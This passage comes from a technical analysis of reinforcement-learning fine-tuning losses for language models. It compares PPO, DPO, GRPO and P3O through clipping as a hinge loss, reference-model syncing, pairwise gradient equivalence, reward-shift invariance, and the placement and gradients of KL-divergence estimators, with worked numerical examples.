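Liu and colleagues removed each change in turn from the instruction-following runs to see which was responsible for the improvement. Syncing accounted for most of it. Without syncing, the models did no better than ordinary offline ones, even with humanline clipping. Clipping alone had a neutral to positive effect, but the offline runs needed it to match online training fully. Syncing every four steps maintained performance, but syncing less often reduced it. Moderate changes to the clipping range made little difference.

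These results count against the claim that clipping is the important thing PPO has and DPO lacks. The theorem concerns clipping, but most of the benefit came from syncing, which Liu and colleagues justify by a moving reference point rather than by probability weighting. Offline GRPO is further evidence against the claim, since it scored lower than offline DPO despite having a clip, which offline DPO lacked. In these experiments, DPO gained more from PPO's practice of comparing the policy with a recent copy of itself than from clipping.

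It is less clear why syncing helps. In the GRPO runs, Liu and colleagues used the same comparison model for the probability ratio and the KL penalty, so syncing also stopped the penalty from pulling the policy back towards the initial model. The benefit could come from a more recent comparison model, from the freedom to move further from the initial model, or from both. Liu and colleagues did find that the timing of the sync matters. An existing method that syncs after the policy update, making the two models identical, did much worse even at its best setting, syncing every 1,024 steps.

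## The view that the two losses differ in kind

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of policy-gradient methods, puts PPO and DPO in separate categories, though it accepts that both start from the same KL-regularised goal. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample responses from the policy, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO instead fits a classifier to recorded comparisons. According to the survey, it therefore "exits the policy gradient frame", and methods outside that frame "produce different gradient directions".

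The claim about gradient directions is false in the simple but important case of one right response and one wrong one. The losses do differ in other ways, which are easiest to see when one also writes PPO's loss as a classifier.

### The clipped surrogate as a hinge loss

A hinge loss trains a classifier to be right by a margin. If the correct label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the classifier outputs $f$, the loss is $\max(0,\, m - yf)$. It falls to zero once the output is on the correct side by at least $m$, and then stays there. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, used this loss to reinterpret PPO, whose gradient also vanishes once a token has moved far enough in the right direction. For one token, the loss is

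$$\ell_t(\theta) = |\hat A_t|\;\max\big(0,\; \epsilon - \mathrm{sign}(\hat A_t)\,(\rho_t - 1)\big)$$

The label is the sign of the advantage, the classifier's output is the probability ratio minus 1, and the margin is $\epsilon$. Each token's loss is weighted by the size of its advantage. For a token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.1, the hinge loss is 0.1 and the clipped surrogate is 1.1. At a ratio of 1.3, the hinge loss is 0 and the surrogate is 1.2. The two add up to $\hat A_t + \epsilon|\hat A_t|$, which doesn't change while PPO trains on the batch, so minimising the hinge loss is the same as maximising the surrogate. In the two-response example without a KL penalty, the average hinge loss starts at 0.064 and reaches zero when A's probability is 0.36, the same point at which the surrogate went flat.

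DPO's loss is also a classification loss. It applies the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, to the difference between two implicit rewards, $\Delta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$. PPO and DPO differ in more than the choice between hinge and logistic losses, which are standard alternatives for the same classification task. SLiC, a method outside the human-aware family, applies a hinge to pairs of responses and is still clearly different from PPO.

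DPO's use of a logarithm is not the important difference either. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) treats PPO as one of a group of hinge losses with different classifiers, one of which replaces $\rho_t - 1$ with $\log\rho_t$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this replacement means the gradient stops at a ratio of 1.22 instead of 1.20 for a good token, and at 0.82 instead of 0.80 for a bad one.

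The larger difference is that PPO classifies single tokens, while DPO classifies pairs of responses. PPO's classifier measures how much more likely a token has become since the old policy generated the batch. DPO's classifier compares how much each response's probability has changed from the reference model, so it can classify a pair correctly even when both responses have become less likely. In PPO, the hinge loss for a good token always rises when the token becomes less likely.

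The labels also differ in that a labeller chooses DPO's before training begins, whereas PPO's are the signs of advantages, which depend on the policy. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, A's label is +1 while its probability is below 0.405 and −1 above that. PPO therefore solves a series of classification problems whose labels change as the policy improves.

The choice of curve does matter when labels conflict. Suppose that 73.1% of labels favour A and $\beta = 1$. With a pairwise hinge loss of margin 0.2, the average loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0.2$, which gives A a probability of 0.234. The result would be the same with a majority of 51% or 99%. With the logistic loss, the average is lowest at $\Delta = 1$, which gives A a probability of 0.405, and a larger majority would raise this. DPO can therefore learn the strength of a preference from how the labels split. Training with a hinge loss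 recovers only which side has the majority, so PPO has to get the strength from the reward.

Even so, the sign of the advantage is often enough to improve the policy. Huang and colleagues' 2021 paper relies on a lemma that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if it makes no action with a positive advantage less likely and no action with a negative advantage more likely. This holds whatever the sizes of the advantages. The 2023 paper adds that a trained critic's sign errors occur mostly when the true advantage is close to zero. These errors do little harm because the loss gives them little weight.

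Huang and colleagues also proved that PPO with the clip converges to the highest possible expected reward when it stores a separate probability for every choice. For a variant with two-layer neural networks, they found that the clipping range $\epsilon$ changes the speed of convergence by a constant factor but does not affect the limit. These proofs assume a fixed reward, so they apply to PPO without a KL penalty. In the two-response example, the limit is a policy that always answers A. DPO's $\beta$ is very different from $\epsilon$ because it determines the final policy.

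### The best policy under ratio limits

In the two-response example, PPO's surrogate has no single best policy. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, pose a stricter problem that does have one. They maximise the unclipped surrogate under the condition that every probability ratio stays between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. In many cases, the solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \big[1 + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde A)\big]\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$$

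Here $\tilde A$ is the action's expected reward minus the median under the old policy, whereas PPO's advantage subtracts the mean. When $\epsilon = 0.2$, actions above the median become 20% more likely and actions below it become 20% less likely. The median is needed because the better actions must gain as much total probability as the others lose.

The two-response example is one of the exceptions. The formula would raise A from 0.2 to 0.24 and lower B from 0.8 to 0.64, but these probabilities add up to 0.88 instead of 1. Ao and colleagues give a similar counterexample, with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The constrained problem still has a solution, in which A rises to its limit of 0.24 and B takes the remaining 0.76, so B's ratio is 0.95.

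They also solve a general version with a smoothing term of strength $\lambda$, which replaces the sign with a gradual curve:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \Big[1 + \epsilon\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\tilde A}{2\lambda}\Big)\Big]\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$$

The median in $\tilde A$ becomes a soft median, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this formula gives exactly 0.24 and 0.76 in the example. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A rises only to about 0.227.

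The optimum of the KL-regularised objective has a different form. It multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them to sum to 1, as the derivation of DPO showed. The table compares the two solutions as A's reward varies, with B's reward fixed at 0 and the old policy equal to the reference model.

| A's reward | Best policy with ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 | Optimum of the KL-regularised goal, $\beta = 1$ |
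|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.649 |

With hard ratio limits, A gains the same amount whether it is slightly better than B or much better. With the exponential formula, the ratios depend on the size of the difference. At a reward of 1, the formula gives A a ratio of 2.02 and B a ratio of 0.74, both outside the permitted range.

However, 0.24 is the probability after one update, while 0.405 is the target for the whole of training. If we repeat the bounded update with the KL penalty inside the reward, A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.24, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.41, then drops to 0.33 because its advantage has become negative. It continues to move back and forth around 0.405. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the updates shrink as the advantages do, and the policy settles at 0.405. Ratio limits are therefore compatible with the shared goal. They affect the intermediate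 policies and, if the updates don't shrink, how close the policy can get to the target.

The exponential form can also describe a single step. If the KL penalty measured divergence from the old policy instead of the reference model, the best policy for that batch would be an exponential tilt of the old policy. One update would still be bounded and the other exponential, but neither would give the final policy.

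Ao and colleagues use their solution to explain PPO. They derive the same hinge formula and interpret it as a distance from a target ratio, which is $1+\epsilon$ for good actions and $1-\epsilon$ for bad ones. On this reading, PPO approximately pushes the policy towards the solution of the bounded problem. The approximation is loose in the two-response example, because the policy cannot exactly match the targets of 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B at the same time. A reaches its target when its probability is 0.24, but PPO does not penalise overshooting a target, so it keeps raising A's probability to 0.36, where B reaches its target.

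Their alternative, bounded policy optimisation (BPO), penalises exceeding the target as much as falling short of it. In the example, its loss is lowest at 0.24. They report that BPO and a group-based version generally matched or beat PPO and GRPO on simulated robots, Atari games and fine-tuning language models for mathematics. The bounded problem may therefore better describe what a PPO-style update should do than what PPO's loss does.

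### Gaikwad's test of equivalence

Whether two losses differ in kind depends on which differences count. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes a formal test for losses that depend on a margin, the difference between two responses' scores. Each method starts with a basic margin and changes it by adding penalties, multiplying it by a weight or applying a function such as the logistic loss. A method is reducible if these changes meet three conditions.

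| Condition | Requirement | Methods that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Each added penalty is a difference between the scores of the two responses | None |
| Pair-independence | The weight may depend on the prompt but not on the pair | GRPO, KTO and three others |
| Monotonicity | The function applied to the margin is strictly monotone | None, according to Gaikwad |

Transitivity means margins must be consistent across responses. If a beats b by 2 points and b beats c by 3, then a must beat c by 5. Every reducible method has a unique standard form, and Gaikwad counts two methods as equivalent if their standard forms match.

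Of the 33 methods in the classification, 25 are reducible, and these have 14 distinct standard forms. The largest group contains DPO and nine other methods. Four of the nine, including SPPO and Nash-MD, come from game theory. Their derivations treat training as a contest between policies, but Gaikwad finds that their margins can be rearranged into DPO's.

Equivalence here means that two methods, at their optimum, rank responses in the same order and make the same ideal decisions. The size of their gradients and the trained models can still differ. The test also ignores where the responses come from, since the DPO group includes two online methods. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar sense of equivalence when they say that PPO and DPO have the same objective, but it is weaker than the one that matters for comparing training runs.

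The test also has a problem with monotonicity. Gaikwad gives IPO's loss as $(\Delta - 1)^2$, which falls until the margin reaches 1 and then rises, so it is not monotone, yet the classification lists IPO as reducible. A hinge loss has a flat part, so it is not strictly monotone either. The groupings are therefore less secure than the term "canonical form" suggests, although the argument about GRPO uses a different condition.

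### The numerical case against GRPO

Gaikwad's argument about GRPO uses four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 1.0 for a, 0.6 for b, 0.3 for c and −0.2 for d. The table shows the advantages of a and b in two groups, measured in standard deviations from each group's mean.

| Responses in the group | a's advantage | b's advantage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
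| a, b, c and d | +1.31 | +0.40 | 0.91 |

(Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation of the larger group and gives the last difference as 0.89.) The rewards of a and b are the same in both groups, but the pair gets less than half the weight in the second. GRPO therefore breaks pair-independence, which DPO can't do because its margin for a pair depends only on those two responses, the prompt and the models.

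The sign of b's advantage depends on the rest of the group. GRPO makes b less likely in the group of two, where it is the worse response, but more likely in the group of four, where it is above average. A pairwise loss given only the label "a beats b" would treat b as the loser in both cases.

Although these groups differ in size, the gap between a's and b's advantages can also change when the group size is fixed, as it normally is in a training run. If a response with a reward of 0.3 replaces d in the group of four, the gap becomes 1.39 instead of 0.91.

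A more serious limitation is that the result depends on dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that the variant Dr. GRPO drops this division. The advantages of a and b then differ by 0.4 in every group, just as their rewards do, and the violation disappears. But b's advantage still changes sign, from −0.2 in the group of two to +0.175 in the original group of four. Gaikwad's test does not detect this change because it uses only differences between responses.

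Gaikwad's table also lists PPO as irreducible, but this does not prove that PPO differs from DPO, because PPO scores each sampled response separately and so has no pair or margin to test. Gaikwad says that PPO is outside the framework and did not fail any of the three conditions, and that comparing policy-gradient methods with each other would need different tools. The argument against GRPO does establish a result about a method related to PPO, but the classification does not settle how PPO relates to DPO.

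### One right response and one wrong response

The best reply to the view that the losses differ in kind comes from the smallest possible group. Suppose GRPO samples two responses, one right and one wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. On the first step after sampling, both probability ratios are 1. If one treats each response as a single action, the gradient of GRPO's surrogate is

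$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \tfrac12\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the right response and $y^-$ the wrong one. For the same pair, DPO moves the policy along

$$g_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\big]$$

The bracketed terms are identical, so the gradients point in the same direction. At the reference model, $\Delta$ is zero, so DPO's weight is $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 1$, the two methods would take the same first step. This contradicts the survey's claim that DPO's gradient direction is different.

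Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, base their account of GRPO on this connection. They define a contrastive loss as one whose gradient raises the probability of good examples and lowers that of bad ones, with any weights, and prove that GRPO and DPO both fit the definition. The definition is broad enough to include ordinary policy-gradient training with an average reward as its baseline. The shared gradient direction for a single pair is therefore a stronger result than the fact that both losses are contrastive.

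The match is exact only for whole responses. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. If the right answer has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 200, each token of the wrong answer gets half as much weight, so the gradient direction no longer matches DPO's. Versions of GRPO that weight every token equally avoid this difference.

### Where the weights part

The two weights are equal at the reference model, but DPO's weight shrinks as the policy separates the pair more clearly than the reference model did. GRPO's ratio resets to 1 with each batch, so a pair with one right and one wrong response always begins with a weight of 0.5. The table shows this difference for the two-response example at $\beta = 1$, where A is the right answer, GRPO has no KL penalty, and DPO trains only on the comparison that A won.

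| Probability of A | DPO's weight | GRPO's first weight for a mixed pair | Share of sampled pairs that are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 0.405 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 10% |

Within a batch, GRPO's weight for the right response grows from 0.5 to 0.6 as its ratio rises to 1.2, then drops to zero. Its weight for the wrong response shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 before dropping to zero. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) describes the advantage, the probability ratio and the clip as jointly setting the size of GRPO's update. None of the three depends directly on how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

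*ConSPO* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO, because the credit a response receives doesn't reflect the current gap in score between right and wrong responses. A pair the policy already separates well gets as much weight as one it ranks the wrong way round. However, GRPO's training signal fades as the policy improves, because fewer pairs contain one right and one wrong response. When A's probability is 0.95, nine pairs in ten are both right or both wrong and contribute nothing. Averaged over all pairs, the weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, so GRPO's average first step with two responses equals the gradient of the pass rate.

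The pairwise directions matter on both accounts. GRPO and DPO agree on the direction for each pair, but they weight pairs differently, so their overall updates can point in opposite directions when pairs in a batch compete for the same model parameter. Suppose one pair pulls a parameter upwards with a strength of 2, and another pulls it downwards with a strength of 1. GRPO gives each pair a weight of 0.5, for a net pull of 0.5 upwards. If the policy already separates the first pair well, and DPO gives that pair a weight of 0.06 and the second a weight of 0.5, the net pull is about 0.38 downwards.

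### Larger groups and the clip

The pairwise form extends to larger groups when every response is either right or wrong. For a group of $K$ responses, $m$ right and $n$ wrong, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* that GRPO's gradient is the average of the bracketed expression over all mixed pairs, multiplied by $\sqrt{mn}/K$. This weight is 0.5 for an evenly split group, 0.43 for one right response in four, and 0.33 for one in eight.

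Every mixed pair within a group has the same weight. Across groups, the weight depends on how many responses were right, so pair-independence fails here as well. It holds only if every group has the same split. Groups of two with one right response all have the same split, so Gaikwad's objection to GRPO doesn't apply to them.

The proof by Truong and colleagues leaves out the clip, and Wu, Ma and colleagues also assume that no ratio has left its range. That assumption is accurate when the trainer takes one step per batch, a setting where *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) likewise fixes the ratio at 1.0 and ignores the clip. When the trainer takes several steps, a fuller formula is necessary. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive one:

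$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i^+,\,1+\epsilon\big) - \max\big(\rho_j^-,\,1-\epsilon\big)\Big]$$

GRPO maximises this expression for each prompt, where $\rho_i^+$ is the ratio of a right response and $\rho_j^-$ is the ratio of a wrong one. Although the formula looks pairwise, the clip acts on each response separately. If a right response has reached a ratio of 1.2 while a wrong one is still at 0.9, the gradient for the right response is zero, but GRPO continues to lower the probability of the wrong one. In DPO the two responses always have equal and opposite weights, so neither can stop contributing to the gradient while the other still does.

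Li, Lan and Qi say that one can omit the shared factor in front of the sum. Omitting it is harmless for a single prompt, because the factor doesn't change which policy is best. With many prompts, the factor determines each prompt's weight, so a group with one right answer in eight has two-thirds of the influence of an evenly split group. They also use the pairwise form in a new method that shows the model wrong solutions while it trains on right ones, and right solutions while it trains on wrong ones. The method raised scores on mathematical benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

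### The evidence from two-response training

Wu, Ma and colleagues tested whether GRPO needs large groups. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, GRPO with two responses per prompt performed about as well as GRPO with sixteen. The two-response version used an eighth as many responses and cut training time by more than 70%.

Wu, Ma and colleagues start their explanation from DPO, which succeeds with one good and one bad response per prompt. If GRPO learns from the same contrast, two responses should be enough for it too. But ordinary policy-gradient theory predicts much the same result. They prove that in a group of two, the average advantage of a response with reward $x$ is $x - p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This is the usual unbiased estimate of how much better the response is than expected. For very large groups, the average advantage is $(x-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which differs only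 by a factor that depends on the prompt. Smaller groups make each estimate noisier, but more prompts per batch can compensate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that pairs work best when the pass rate is between 30% and 70%. On hard prompts, both responses usually fail and the pair provides no signal. At a pass rate of 5%, only 9.5% of pairs are mixed, with one right and one wrong response, whereas 56% of groups of sixteen contain at least one right response. This comparison makes pairs look worse than they are, because sixteen responses can form eight pairs, and the chance that at least one of those pairs is mixed is 55%. Pairs are therefore at a disadvantage on a hard prompt if the trainer samples only one pair, but not if it samples as many responses as it would for a group.

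The result therefore supports using small groups more clearly than it supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that GRPO "is secretly DPO". With two responses per prompt, GRPO still samples from the current policy and uses probability ratios to the old policy. Its update favours the better response over the worse one, as DPO's does, but it does not depend on the reference model in the way DPO's does.

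Truong and colleagues make a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions over several turns with search and coding tools, and proposed DPO as a way to follow GRPO's direction with less compute. For each DPO pair, they sampled four attempts from the current policy and took the best and the worst. Their full method also compares intermediate steps and gives more weight to hard pairs. The table shows accuracy on two sets of search questions, a test of general assistants and a mathematics competition. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for tasks with several turns.

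| Benchmark | DPO | Flow-GRPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 61.6% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| 2Wiki | 61.5% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| GAIA | 21.3% | 33.1% | 41.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

Plain DPO did worse than Flow-GRPO on all four, despite sharing its pairwise gradient direction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because DPO used only two of the four attempts and its scores included small deductions for length and tool use. Truong and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.001, which keeps DPO's weight almost constant. The log ratios would have to differ by about 1,000 nats before the weight fell from half of $\beta$ to about a quarter of $\beta$. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer similar performance from a shared gradient direction. The full method's success shows that a pairwise loss can beat Flow-GRPO when it learns from more detailed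 comparisons.

### Reward shifts that depend only on the prompt

Another proposed difference is how the two methods respond when the rewards of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount. Such a shift can't be detected by comparing the responses. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) argues that an algorithm should make the same update with or without the shift. It proves that DPO does and that PPO does not, "given the same initialization of V", where V is the critic.

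Whether the shift cancels depends on the critic. In the two-response example without a KL penalty, a shift of 10 changes the rewards of A and B from 1 and 0 to 11 and 10, and the expected reward at the start from 0.2 to 10.2. If the critic predicts the new expected reward exactly, the advantages are still 0.8 and −0.2, so the clipped surrogate is unchanged. The shift also cancels token by token if the critic is exact at every position and PPO doesn't discount later rewards. With discounting, a positive shift would favour short responses, because they receive the extra reward sooner.

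Suppose the critic has not yet adjusted and still predicts 0.2, so the advantages are 10.8 for A and 9.8 for B. Averaged over the policy's responses, the first gradient is the same as before, because a baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average. But both advantages are now positive, so the clip limits increases in either response's probability, and the surrogate is highest when A's probability is 0.24 instead of being flat from 0.36. Gradients from small batches are also noisier. If a batch contains one response, it will be B 80% of the time, and PPO will make B more likely even though B is the worse answer.

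The theorem is therefore about PPO with a learned critic, where the effect fades as the critic adjusts. The theorem doesn't show a difference between the clipped surrogate and DPO. GRPO also uses the clipped surrogate, but it subtracts the group's mean reward, so the shift cancels at once. For a pair with rewards of 11 and 10, the normalised advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0.

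Wu, Zhu and colleagues' own method, pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O), removes the critic in a similar way. It starts from the policy gradient with the expected reward as its baseline, then uses a second sampled response to estimate that baseline. When the two responses play both roles in turn, the gradient becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\rho(y_1)\,\rho(y_2)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\Big]$$

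A reward shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the reward difference. For each pair, the last factor in P3O's gradient has the same direction as DPO's gradient. P3O weights this factor by the reward difference, corrected for changes in the policy since sampling, whereas DPO's weight depends on the implicit rewards. In the two-response example, P3O's average gradient at the start equals that of the unclipped PPO surrogate with an exact baseline.

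P3O can apply PPO's clip to each response separately or to the pair jointly. Under the joint version, moving $\log(\pi_\theta(y_1)/\pi_\theta(y_2))$ from its old value improves the objective only up to a limit. This log ratio is also the quantity in DPO's margin, except that P3O measures its change from the old policy instead of the reference model. The joint clip works like the pairwise hinge described earlier, with the reward difference as an extra weight. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the joint clip stops the increase in A's probability at 0.234 in the first batch, while PPO's separate clips let the probability reach 0.36.

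Wu, Zhu and colleagues found the joint version more stable, and in their tests P3O achieved more reward than PPO or DPO for the same divergence from the reference model. They hypothesise that PPO and P3O updates are each meant to improve the reward, while DPO moves towards its target policy by a different measure of distance. If so, DPO's intermediate policies may not offer a good trade-off between reward and divergence, even if the final policy would.

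## Where the KL penalty acts in each method

PPO and DPO both use a reference model and a coefficient $\beta$, and the derivation of DPO gives $\beta$ the same meaning in both. In actual training, however, $\beta$ multiplies different quantities, which is the first serious difficulty for the view that the methods share a goal. PPO multiplies it by a divergence that the trainer estimates from the policy's own responses. DPO multiplies it by log ratios on recorded responses and never measures how the policy's probabilities for other responses have changed.

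### Two restraints with different anchors

In PPO, the clip acts on each update from the old policy, while the KL penalty acts on the total drift from the reference model. Clipping alone does not limit that drift, as the earlier six-round calculation showed. Even if no update raised a token's probability by more than a factor of 1.2, the probability could grow from 0.001 to 0.9 in 38 batches. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning runs of thousands of steps.

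A softer restraint than the clip makes the division of labour exact. Suppose the trainer charges $\eta$ times the KL divergence from the old policy as well as $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The best policy for one batch is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}^{\,\eta/(\beta+\eta)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta+\eta}\Big)$$

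In the two-response example with $\beta = \eta = 1$, A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.29, 0.35 and 0.37 over three batches, and eventually settles at 0.405. Changing $\eta$ affects how quickly the probability settles, but not its final value. With $\beta = 0$, every batch multiplies A's odds by $e^{1/\eta}$, so its probability keeps rising towards 1. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* notes that researchers have paid little attention to the trade-off between these two restraints, and proposes a single objective that balances them.

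The KL penalty limits the policy's total drift only if the reference model stays fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the KL-regularised problem $k$ times, with the latest policy as the new reference each time, gives the same policy as solving it once with $\beta/k$. In the example, A's probability would rise to 0.405, then 0.65, then 0.83. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but resetting the reference achieved a much higher true reward than using a smaller $\beta$, which the argument can't explain. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, count a reference model that follows the policy as a moving average among the key factors in their best PPO results.

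### The penalty in the reward and in the loss

In classic RLHF, the trainer subtracts $\beta$ times each token's log ratio from the reward and adds the reward model's score at the final token. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, explains that this avoids complicating the calculation of the advantages.

Moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss changes how clipping affects it, as well as changing the advantages. A penalty in the reward passes through the clipped surrogate, so it has no effect on a token whose gradient the clip has set to zero. A penalty in the loss has its own gradient, so it still affects those tokens. However, it lacks the probability ratio that corrects for samples from the old policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, observe that implementations usually leave this correction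 out.

The gradient also depends on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. In the reward, the estimated divergence is a fixed number that scales the gradient of the response's log probability. If the penalty is in the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself, which can give the wrong gradient even when the estimate is right on average.

### Three estimators and their gradients

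The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from samples. Most use one of three formulas that John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, described in a blog post. With $u = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, they are

$$k_1 = \log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = \tfrac1u - 1 + \log u$$

The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ over the policy's own responses both equal the KL divergence. A single value of $k_1$ can be negative, while $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less. The average of $k_2$ differs from the KL divergence, but only slightly when the two models are similar.

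The true gradient has two parts, because changing the weights changes both the log ratio and how often the policy produces each response:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log u\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The last term is zero because it equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$, the gradient of a sum of probabilities that always add up to 1. Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the remaining term.

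If $k_1$ goes in the loss instead, the software can't differentiate through the sampling, so it computes only $\nabla k_1$. The reference model's probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the gradient and leaves only $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, whose average is zero. The $k_1$ term therefore adds noise but no KL penalty, whatever $\beta$ is.

Differentiating $k_2$ gives $\log u\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, whose average is the correct gradient. Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-1/u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, whose average is the gradient of the divergence with the policy and reference model swapped. The table shows these results for the two-response example when A's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.36. The true divergence is 0.069, and its gradient with respect to A's probability is 0.811.

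| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient, in the reward | Gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −0.223 | 0.069 | 0.811 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.148 | 0.811 |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.116 | 0.694 |

Tang and Munos (2025) set out these results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and found the faulty versions in popular open-source code. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* presents the match between $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss as a new result, but it already follows from the gradient Tang and Munos derived for $k_2$ four months earlier.

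Putting $k_3$ in the reward can push the policy further from the reference, which is a worse problem than a weak gradient. This happens because $k_3$ is positive whether a response's probability has risen or fallen. Suppose A's probability has fallen to 0.1, half its reference value. A correct penalty would raise it again. With $k_3$ in the reward, the policy receives a penalty of $0.31\beta$ each time it produces A and almost none when it produces B, so A becomes even rarer.

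With $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, but Tang and Munos show that training ends at a different policy, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the end point. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, instead of the gradient of $p$. If A is the right answer, these rules give the following end points at $\beta = 1$.

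| Reward part | KL part | A's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | Correct gradient | 0.405 |
| Plain pass rate | $k_3$ in the loss | 0.447 |
| GRPO's normalised advantages | Correct gradient | 0.68 |
| GRPO's normalised advantages | $k_3$ in the loss | 0.67 |
| Either | $k_1$ in the loss | 1 |

Only the first row is the optimum from which DPO was derived. PPO with the penalty in the reward therefore has the same goal as DPO, but GRPO in its usual form does not, even with perfect optimisation.

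### Experiments on the placement of the penalty

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with fresh samples at each step and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. They calculated each response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation.

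With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs behaved as if they had no KL penalty, as the theory predicts, and others became unstable, probably because of the added noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$. The other two combinations were stable, but $k_1$ in the reward produced better models than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama scored 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the science questions.

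A further test makes it likely that having the correct gradient matters more than where the penalty is placed. Adding either $k_1$ or $k_3$ to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, and every version that did so outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference in performance by the policy's entropy or its divergence from the reference model, so the mechanism is still unclear.

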